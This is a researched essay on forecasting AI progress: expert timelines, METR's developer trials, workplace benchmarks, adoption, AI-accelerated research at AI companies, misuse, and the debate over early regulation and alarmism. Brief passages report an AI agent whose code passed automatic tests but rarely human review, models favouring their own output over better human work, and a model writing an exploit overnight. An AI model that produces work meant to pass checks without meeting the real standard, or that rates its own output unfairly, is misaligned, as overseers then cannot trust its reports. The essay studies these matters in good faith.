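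In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025), Carlini recommends very wide ranges. He would not be surprised if language models could do most mental work better than experts within three to five years, or if after five years they had improved only in ordinary ways. A range this wide reflects his uncertainty, but it is little help to people making plans, and it will score worse than a narrower range that turns out to be right.

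### How far apart experts are on dates

On 25 November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*. The panel that LEAP surveyed in April and May 2026 appears to expect AGI decades later than he does. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

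They are forecasting different things. Legg defines minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do the mental tasks most people typically do, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. He expects full AGI, which would also match exceptional human achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years later.

To meet LEAP's definition, a system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour. The panel also forecast when most of its members would agree that such a system exists, which could be some time after it does. Legg's forecast of 2027 and the panel's forecast of 2050 could therefore both be correct.

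The panel's dates are also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. If it does, experts put the chance of it arriving by 2039 at 25% and by 2050 at 50%. Multiplying these by 0.8 gives rough overall chances of 20% and 40%.

Definitions do not account for the whole disagreement. Hassabis, Legg's colleague at DeepMind, said in 2026 that he expected AGI in two to three years, and by AGI he means human-level ability across a broad range of thinking. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) leaves little doubt that he expects something much more demanding than Legg's minimal version. The panel answered before the mathematical proofs of summer and autumn 2026, and some members may since have moved their forecasts to earlier dates. The members also disagree with one another. In the 2025 surveys, Murphy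 and colleagues found that differences between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest.

Forecasts on narrower questions can be checked sooner. Nate Silver, known for his election forecasts, predicted that AI would take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters. The economist Tyler Cowen predicted one to two years, which was much closer. The Forecasting Research Institute examined the question in *How well can large language models predict the future?* and has since reported that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, its own test of predictions about real events.

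### A record that would settle the matter

To find out whether expert forecasts err in one direction, someone would have to ask the same people the same questions every year and publish every result. The panel should include AI researchers, company staff, sceptics and superforecasters, all offered the same reward for accuracy. Someone with no stake in the answers should draw the questions at random from a long list.

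Forecasters should be asked questions in pairs. For radiology, one question would be how accurately AI will read a fixed set of new scans in three years, and the other would be how many radiologists hospitals will employ. For driving, the pair might be the rate of serious errors per million miles and the number of paid driverless trips. If forecasters were regularly too low on the first question of each pair and too high on the second, the popular view would be right.

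If an unbiased panel forecasts 40 unrelated questions, its medians should be too low on about 20. They would be too low on 30 or more by luck only about once in a thousand such surveys. But questions about AI are rarely unrelated. One good model can raise every score in the same month, so 40 answers from a single year may amount to only a few separate tests. The record would need to cover many years, including at least one in which progress slowed. LEAP could supply part of it, and the next questions from the 2022 tournament can be scored in 2030.

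## Why a measured capability does not settle what will follow from it

Someone who knows exactly how well an AI system reads scans still cannot say how many radiologists hospitals will employ in five years. The system first has to be useful on scans of a real hospital's patients as well as on test images. Hospitals then have to buy it and change how their staff work before it can affect jobs, waiting times or deaths.

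Each of these steps can go worse or better than a test score suggests. The system may make too many mistakes for a doctor to rely on it, or it may lack information the doctor has, such as what the patient said that morning. It may cost more than it saves, or a regulator may forbid its use. But staff may also learn which scans to leave to the system, and a hospital that saves money on each scan may decide to do more of them.

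The uncertainty grows with each step. Suppose that in tests AI can do 60% of the tasks in an occupation. Suppose also that half of these go well enough in practice, that a third of employers use AI for them, and that AI cuts the time they take by 40%. The saving across the whole occupation is then:

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.33 × 0.4 ≈ 4% of working time

A forecaster might know the first number exactly and still be wrong by a factor of two, in either direction, about each of the others. The true saving could then be anywhere from 0.5% to 32%.

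How much time an AI saves at work depends on more than its accuracy on a test. Suppose a report takes an employee an hour to write, and an AI writes it correctly 95% of the time. The employee checks every report and rewrites the bad ones. If a check takes ten minutes, the average report takes 13 minutes of the employee's time. If the mistakes are so hard to find that a check takes 55 minutes, the average is 58 minutes, so the AI saves only two minutes per report.

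### METR's trials with programmers

The study in which AI slowed experienced programmers was a randomised trial by METR. Between February and June 2025, 16 developers worked on 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well. One of them, who writes on domenic.me, worked on jsdom, an attempt to build most of a web browser engine in JavaScript. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task and compared how long the developers took. Because chance decided which tasks got AI, a difference in average time should come from the AI rather than the choice of tasks.

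The developers took about 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected it to save them about 24% of their time, and afterwards they believed it had saved about 20%. Even a 2% slowdown, the low end of the interval, is far from a 20% saving.

Part of the explanation may be that the job requires more than working code. When METR ran an AI agent on a small set of tasks from the trial, the agent's code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed human review.

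METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) published these results in February:

| Group | Time taken with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Returning developers, second trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers, second trial | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

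The later estimates suggest that AI saved time, but both ranges include zero. METR considers the new data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off.

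One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Leaving out such tasks can hide a large saving. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take five hours each with or without AI, and two that take 20 hours each by hand and two hours each with AI. AI cuts the total from 80 hours to 44, a saving of 45%. If the developer withholds the two long tasks, the trial will show no saving.

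Developers who ran several agents at once also struggled to say how long any one task had taken, and one developer finished none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the increase. It is considering other designs, such as giving everyone the same tasks or having each developer use AI for all tasks or none. The second design would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but would make it even harder to recruit those who depend on AI most.

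### Freelance projects and office work

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on freelance projects that people have already been paid to do. It measures how often the agents' work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent initially met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% each for its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

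The share of projects done acceptably rose from one in 40 to about two in five in 13 months. Anyone who had cited the first result as proof that AI was far from doing paid work would soon have had to withdraw the argument. Still, a freelance project usually comes with a written brief and the necessary files, so the client has already worked out what needs doing, which is a large part of the work in many office jobs. The client also has to check every project when only about two in five are acceptable.

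*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a test that Epoch AI built from its staff's regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models have to gather context and use tools, and Epoch AI judges them by the standards it sets for people. In October 2026 the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's work in November. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie for first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but on this work Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65%.

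An index can hide such a difference because it combines strengths in different fields. Lee breaks down the earlier pair's scores in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164 but trailed by 164 to 167 in software engineering. An employer who wanted a model for programming and chose the one with the higher overall score would have picked the weaker of the two for that work.

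Hong's results also suggest which abilities the usual tests miss. In research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking a model to check its own report would be a poor safeguard. Epoch AI is one small organisation with its own standards, and another employer might have ranked the two models differently. An 82% score is also hard to interpret, because the report may be nearly ready to use if it lacks only good formatting, or may be worthless if it lacks the main finding.

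Price can matter as much as quality. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, published in the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, that Fable 5.2 already costs more than it is worth for many tasks. They therefore left government and real estate out of their benchmark and included fields such as chip design, finance and cybersecurity, where they think the best models will matter most. If they are right, a new top model could greatly affect a few industries and barely affect the rest.

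### The pace of adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on adoption than on capability. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed society enormously but over decades. They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products companies build with those methods, and people's decisions to use the products. Even a sudden advance in methods would then have to pass through two slower stages.

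Electricity is their main historical example. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, economists could find little effect from electric motors in productivity statistics. Factory owners who simply replaced steam with electricity gained little. The large gains came when they rearranged whole factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained people. They could learn how to do this only through trial and error in each industry.

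The essay also describes a tool that Epic, a hospital software company, sold for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. This predicted sepsis very well in the old records used for testing, because doctors prescribe antibiotics to treat sepsis, but in a ward the information came too late to be useful. Such failures give hospitals and regulators good reason to move slowly.

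Narayanan and Kapoor call the more general problem a gap between capability and reliability. A program can learn chess by playing itself millions of times in a few hours, because nobody is hurt when it loses. Developers of self-driving cars needed more than two decades, because safety limited how fast the cars could learn on real roads. Much of the knowledge in a company is also unwritten, so an AI system cannot learn it by reading.

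Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence on how much people use AI is weaker, mostly because it is old. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. That share had reached 5.7% by the end of 2025, which is still small but more than forecasters expected. The comparison with electricity may also mislead, because factories had to buy motors, whereas most office workers already have a computer. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that having access to a product is different from changing one's habits to benefit from it.

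AI might also make adoption easier. An agent that can read a company's files, question its staff and learn from corrections could collect some of the context it now lacks. How well future systems do this will depend partly on their capability, so faster progress in methods could shorten the later stages too. The strength of Narayanan and Kapoor's case therefore depends on how much of the delay comes from people, laws and institutions rather than from the limits of AI.

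### AI that speeds up AI research

AI companies face few of these delays. They can use a new model on the day it finishes training, and they already have the code, data and experts that it needs. They do not have to persuade a customer to change suppliers. If the model helps to build a better one, capabilities can grow quickly even while hospitals and law firms are still deciding what to buy.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated that in October 2026 the company's agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied a good deal by task. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model for its users).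 Some researchers used as much as $23,000 worth of AI a day.

These figures do not mean that research goes twice as fast. Suppose programming takes up 40% of a researcher's week and AI makes it ten times faster. The same work now takes 64% of a week, so the researcher gets about 1.6 times as much done. Even instant programming would raise this only to about 1.7. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) warned that overall progress would probably rise more slowly than its measures of activity, because research has many other bottlenecks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

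Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a detailed summary of METR's attempt to measure the overall effect at Anthropic. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company for 11 weeks, where they held about 15 interviews and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

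The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that scores on it had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the change, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

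The estimate also depends on models that the public cannot use. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise steady progress. The internal models make that reading much harder to defend. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

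METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration in Anthropic's benchmark progress. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks other factors probably helped start it in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence for AI's share. METR also found that AI could not yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life".

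Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic removed evidence from METR's report, including key intermediate measures, estimates of how fast its methods were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Even seeing that evidence might not settle the matter, because METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations and left both its own researchers and Anthropic's very uncertain. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work.

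A measurement can be repeated without its qualifications. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. This fairly summarizes METR's best guess but omits that the guess applies only to well-specified tasks. METR is uncertain how these scores relate to wider abilities, and Anthropic's benchmarks are becoming too easy to measure further progress well. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure in public models too.

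Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of its research pace that is plausibly due to AI as a threshold, so a slightly different estimate of the speedup could change what the policy requires. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators.

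If AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Models improve partly because builders train them with more computing power and partly because of better methods. If each normally contributes half and computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. A simple model treats this as equally important as their labour:

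speed of improvement in methods = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

To triple the speed with the same computing power, a company would need nine times as much labour. Cotra's own range is four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. This increase would be more like giving each researcher ten days for every calendar day than like hiring ten times as many people, since large teams lose time to coordination.

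Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, which is close to Cotra's figure. But the programmers in METR's first trial believed AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. In May, METR (2026) judged Anthropic's earlier survey of 16 staff to be weak evidence about risk, partly because people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. In April, Redwood Research considered even a fourfold gain of this kind very unlikely for an earlier model (*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*).

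Some people expect each better model to speed up research enough to produce the next one sooner. After METR's assessment, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved its forecasts of fully automated AI research to earlier dates. Continued acceleration depends on whether the gain in research speed outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas and the shortage of computing power for experiments. Anthropic withheld much of the evidence about these bottlenecks.

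Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's role in its own development to grow gradually. They say their argument about the economy would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast, so METR's finding does not refute it. Anthropic could double its pace of progress while most companies took years to use the results. Narayanan and Kapoor also believe that risks, like benefits, come mainly from deployment. But a company that lets powerful agents run its research has, in an important sense, already deployed them, and something could go wrong there before any customer has access.

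### Misuse by a few people

Economic effects are averages over many people, so they grow only as many of them change how they work, whereas a single person can cause harm by misusing a model. Suppose ten million people use a model and ten of them try to break into hospital computers with it. Those ten will not show up in productivity statistics, and almost certainly not in a survey of users, but if one of them succeeds, the attack could shut down a hospital.

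Several of the obstacles that slow businesses down hardly matter to an attacker. An unreliable tool is of little use to a hospital, but an attacker can keep trying exploits until one works. An attacker also needs neither a regulator's approval nor well-documented code. Claude Mythos Preview wrote an exploit overnight for Anthropic engineers without security training, with no need to reorganise a workplace first.

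Slow economic growth from AI is poor evidence that the risk of misuse is low. A strong result on a dangerous task does not prove that the risk is high either, because attackers face other obstacles. Someone with correct instructions for making a biological weapon would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, and few people want to make one. Estimating the danger requires knowing how many people might try, how much AI improves their chance of success, how much damage they could do and how well others could stop them.

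A trial like METR's could help with the second question. Researchers could give beginners a harmless task that requires similar skills, let half of them use AI, and compare the two groups. Even then, the average result might matter less than the results of the best few participants, since an attack needs only one person to succeed.

Slow adoption could also increase the danger. Defenders can use AI to find and repair software flaws, but a repair protects only the organisations that install it. An attacker with one model may need only a night, while a hospital may need months to test an update on all its machines. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, the ability of society to withstand and recover from harm, as the main protection against catastrophe. That would require defenders to adopt new tools considerably faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect the rest of the economy to.

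## Whether to regulate before the evidence is in, and the charge of alarmism

Governments have to decide how to regulate AI systems whose abilities even the builders misjudge. Some people who favour early rules think that politics works against them. Their argument has five steps:

1. Nobody knows exactly what a new AI system can do.
2. A regulator therefore has to act on an estimate.
3. If the system turns out to be weak, or if the rule works, nothing visible happens.
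4. People then ridicule the regulator as an alarmist.
5. Regulators learn to wait until they can point to actual harm.

The record of surprises and missed forecasts supports the view that regulators have to act on an estimate of the danger, since even doing nothing assumes something about it. Bengio and colleagues call this problem an "evidence dilemma" in the International AI Safety Report. Early rules may prove unnecessary or ineffective, but a government that waits for strong evidence may be unprepared when a dangerous capability arrives.

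However, a regulator has options besides a strict rule or no rule. It can pay for tests, make companies report what they find, or write a rule that takes effect only under stated conditions. The rest of the argument is about how people react to warnings, and the evidence on that is mixed.

### What ten failed warnings show

Campaigners for AI rules often appeal to the precautionary principle, and their opponents to an "innovation principle". Kaivanto (2025) argues that the two are compatible in their weak forms, which require a regulator to consider both the benefits lost by wrongly blocking a useful technology and the damage done by wrongly allowing a harmful one.

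Suppose a rule costs 10 units and halves the chance of a harm that would cost 1,000. If that chance is p without the rule, the rule saves 0.5 × p × 1,000, or 500p, on average. This is more than 10 whenever p is above 2%. A regulator who puts the chance at 5% should therefore adopt the rule, even though the harm would probably not have happened without it.

If a calibrated regulator issues ten independent warnings of this kind, each with a 5% chance of coming true, the chance that none does is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the regulator also imposes the ten rules, each chance falls to 2.5%, and the chance of no harm rises to about 78%. The rules cost 100 in total and prevent harm worth 250 on average, so they are worth imposing even though all ten warnings would usually look like false alarms.

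But someone who warns only of imaginary dangers leaves the same record. Suppose observers at first think it equally likely that the warner is calibrated or is a crank whose warnings never come true. After ten failed warnings, with no rules in force, the chance that the warner is calibrated is:

0.60 / (0.60 + 1) ≈ 37%

The people who mock the warner have a point, because the record of failed warnings is evidence against the warner and can be enough to change a decision. At the start, observers should give the next warning a 2.5% chance of coming true (half of 5%), which justifies the rule. After ten failures, they should give it a 1.9% chance, which is just too low to justify the rule.

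If the rules were in force throughout, the lack of harm is weaker evidence against the warner. The chance that the warner is calibrated is then 44%, and the next warning has a 2.2% chance of coming true without a new rule, so acting on it is still worthwhile. Observers who forget that earlier rules may have worked will stop trusting the warner too soon.

With rarer dangers, a warner's record is almost no evidence of whether they are calibrated. If they warned a hundred times of a 0.1% chance of harm and no harm followed, the chance that they are calibrated would fall only from 50% to about 48%. Yet if the harm would cost 100,000 instead of 1,000, a rule that costs 10 would be worth having even at a 0.02% chance of harm. People who argue about AI catastrophes therefore have to examine the reasons for a warning, because they will learn little from counting earlier ones.

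### The release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion weights, but published only a much smaller version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses the company feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation, spam and phishing. OpenAI called its decision an experiment and admitted it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It also expected that other researchers could reproduce the model.

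Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, describes a largely negative reaction among academics who worked on language. They claimed that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract attention. Yann LeCun joked that every new human could also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop making babies.

Others had more practical objections. VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat to society* reports that François Chollet, who created a popular programming library for neural networks, was among those who called the decision fear-mongering and a publicity stunt. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at Nvidia, thought it would hurt students and academics with few resources and do little to stop malicious people from copying the model. The Electronic Frontier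 Foundation, a digital rights group, agreed the risks deserved a debate but objected to hinting at dangers without backing them up.

According to The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator*, headlines announced an AI too dangerous to release when OpenAI had meant only that it could not be sure the model was safe. The article blames OpenAI as well as the headlines, because the company had briefed selected journalists in advance and mixed news of one model with a discussion of language models in general.

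The reaction to GPT-2 does not fit the ridicule argument very well, because the mockery began within days, long before anyone could know whether the model would do harm. Critics objected to the thin evidence, the publicity and the burden on other researchers, not to a failed prediction. OpenAI could have handled all three differently.

OpenAI then released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, and used the time between releases to study them. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from three sizes of the model. OpenAI's write-up, *GPT-2*, gives average scores of 6.07 out of 10 for a medium version, 6.72 for a larger one and 6.91 for the full model. The full model scored only slightly higher than the version before it, which made OpenAI more willing to release it. Another group showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write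 propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI found "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

That finding has at least two explanations. GPT-2 may have been too weak to help propagandists much, or the delay may have helped, since the public had only smaller versions for most of the year. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, several outsiders reproduced the model in whole or in part, so secrecy alone cannot have achieved much. One of them, Connor Leahy, said he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI but later changed his mind. He went on to campaign for a worldwide cap on the computing power used to train AI.

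By August some observers had a more balanced view. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned the fanfare. Despite the ridicule, OpenAI held something back again in 2026, when it limited Astra's strongest cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers. A regulator, unlike a company, needs political support to make such a choice.

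### The charge of crying wolf

GPT-2 has become a standard example in a broader complaint about alarmism. At a panel in December 2024, the journalist Kevin Roose said people were starting to discount safety advocates' predictions because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world".

Safety advocates reply that their critics confuse proposals with predictions. Someone can support a rule for large models without believing that the next one will cause a disaster, just as a driver can wear a seat belt without expecting a crash. OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 concerned spam and fake news, and it never forecast a catastrophe. Other warnings are too recent to judge. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton said that AI smarter than people might arrive in five to 20 years, so nobody can call it wrong before 2043.

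This reply is fair, but a warning without a date can never be proved wrong, and one with a date 20 years away gives listeners no way to judge the forecaster until then. People who give such warnings could help by also forecasting nearer events, such as which dangerous tasks AI agents will be able to complete next year. They could also state their probabilities. Listeners who take a 5% chance as a prediction that the event will happen will count nearly every sound warning as a false alarm.

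Some critics exaggerate the historical record when they say that people have always thought new technologies would end the world. Victorian doctors worried that the motion of trains might drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers feared overhead electric wires after some fatal accidents, but these were fears of local harm. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, agreed before Canadian members of parliament that many people who warned about past technologies were wrong, but said that some were right, as with nuclear weapons (transcript on openparliament.ca). A list of past scares cannot show whether today's warnings are right.

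*The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025) makes a different criticism, that the warnings helped create the danger. DeepMind found its first investor, Peter Thiel, through a group that warned about AI, and similar warnings inspired the founders of OpenAI. Landau-Taylor expects that if campaigners convince the US government that AI will decide humanity's future, it will likewise develop AI, for military purposes, instead of stopping it. He also doubts that delay helps, because the institutions that have to manage AI may be getting worse.

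Landau-Taylor's history is persuasive about where the money and enthusiasm came from, but it cannot show how much later the same advances in AI would have come without the warnings. He also wrote in January 2025 that there was no good reason to expect superhuman AI soon. The proofs of 2026 make that position harder to defend, though they do not establish that superhuman AI is near. Either way, his main point holds that a warning can do harm through what it encourages other people to build. A simple comparison of rules and harms leaves this out.

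### False alarms in other fields

Health and environmental regulators have faced the same accusation for decades. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) examines 88 cases, gathered from the literature and interviews with experts, in which a government had supposedly regulated a danger that did not exist. It concludes that only four were in fact false alarms.

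In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least 67% confidence, that the risk was not real. About a third of the cases they rejected were real risks, such as acid rain, which damaged some mountain forests. In another third, the science was unsettled, as with the long-term use of mobile phones. In some of the rest, no government had acted. Health agencies never restricted the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, for instance, despite the scare about autism.

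Hansen and Tickner go too far in concluding that the fear of false alarms is misplaced. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that their criteria label many uncertain risks as real although nobody has demonstrated any harm. Cox adds that they sometimes treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. If all the unsettled cases turned out to be harmless, the number of false alarms would rise from four to about 33.

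The 88 cases also came mostly from a few critics of regulation, so they can show how often such critics were right, but not how often precautionary rules in general prove needless. The study supports the narrower conclusion that many accusations of needless regulation are wrong or premature.

One of the four genuine cases resembles the story in the ridicule argument. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died. The virus resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed 40 to 50 million people. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country, and said, "I would rather be ahead of the curve than behind it."

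About 40 million Americans received the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. By mid-December officials had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disease of the nerves, and six deaths. The disease was more common among vaccinated people, so officials suspended the programme. The press accused the government of incompetence and wasting public money, and more than 4,100 lawsuits followed.

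Ford's decision looks better given what he knew. Flu pandemics had cost the country $7 billion in 1957 and $3.9 billion in 1968. If vaccination could halve a loss of $3.9 billion, then spending $135 million on it was reasonable if the chance of a pandemic was above about 7%, ignoring side effects. Ford's advisers had several reasons to think the chance was higher, including that every new strain they knew of had led to a major epidemic.

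Yet the critics had stronger objections than that the flu never came. The vaccine had apparently injured people, and the committee had never properly discussed one scientific adviser's suggestion to make the vaccine and store it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. The head of the Center for Disease Control thought distributing the vaccine would take too long once people were falling ill. He may have been right, but an open debate would have given the government a better defence.

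Weather forecasters issue enough warnings for researchers to test whether false alarms lead people to ignore later ones. Roughly three in four American tornado warnings have been false alarms. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. But in a 2019 study, JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto surveyed more than 4,000 residents of the south-eastern states and found that the local rate of false alarms did not predict whether people took shelter. Respondents also thought the warnings were more accurate than they were.

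The disagreement may arise because few people count a forecaster's mistakes. If listeners respond to what they believe a forecaster's record is, one famous mistake can damage the forecaster's credibility more than many forgotten ones. That would help explain why people still bring up GPT-2. Tornado warnings are also a favourable case, since everyone knows that tornadoes exist and a warning expires within the hour.

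The year 2000 computer problem shows how hard it is to tell a prevented disaster from a false alarm. Many old programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might have read 2000 as 1900. Programmers spent years correcting them. When almost nothing went wrong on 1 January 2000, many people concluded that the danger had been imaginary.

That conclusion was too simple, because the programmers had found and fixed real faults. But sceptics point out that countries which prepared much less, such as Italy, also had few serious failures. Comparing places that took different amounts of care is the right kind of evidence, but it is not decisive here, because those countries used a good deal of software that programmers elsewhere had already repaired. It still suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary, even if the problem was real.

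A rule that prevents harm can still have visible effects. A government can compare regions with and without the rule, count near misses, or test in a laboratory what the system would have done without it. AI regulators will find this harder if every leading company follows the same rule at the same time.

### The backlash of 2024

After ChatGPT appeared, several groups proposed strict rules for powerful AI models. Techdirt's *2024: AI Panic Flooded The Zone* (2024), an opinion article by the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, argues against these rules.

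Her strongest examples are proposed limits on the computation used to train models. The Center for AI Safety had proposed a ban on freely downloadable models trained with more than 10²³ operations, less than GPT-3 used in 2020. The ban would have covered Meta's Llama 2, which people downloaded and used without any catastrophe. Other groups proposed limits at 10²⁵ operations, and one report raised the possibility of jail for people who released models above its threshold. The investor Rohit Krishnan said the danger line was "always just a bit higher than where we are today".

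Critics also objected to the burden that rules place on companies. Gabriele Mazzini, the lead author of the European Union's AI Act, said the bar had perhaps been set too high and that some companies might not have enough legal certainty to proceed. Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, wrote that regulatory barriers were particularly hard on young technology companies.

A related complaint is that rules favour the largest firms. Suppose compliance costs any company $5 million a year. That is half the revenue of a company that earns $10 million, but only 0.05% of the revenue of one that earns $10 billion. The large company might welcome the rule if it drove smaller rivals out.

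The criticism of the thresholds is largely right. The computing power used in training is easy to measure and known in advance, but it is a poor guide to danger, and a threshold that looks high today may cover ordinary models in two years. Weiss-Blatt goes too far when she writes that every such proposal predicted doom above its threshold. The Future of Life Institute, for instance, wanted stricter regulation of models above 10²⁵ operations, which is not the same as predicting that they would cause a catastrophe. Even so, putting harmless models in the same legal category as dangerous ones gives people a reason to ignore an advocate's next proposal.

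The main political test came in California, where a bill known as SB-1047 would have required builders of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and made them liable if they did not. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so most start-ups would not have been directly covered, but many of them feared that it would discourage other companies from sharing the models that start-ups relied on. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

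Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, though his request for rules better grounded in evidence could be a sign that regulators had learned to wait. He objected in part that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous in some uses. That objection was about which models a rule should cover, and it does not show that he feared ridicule.

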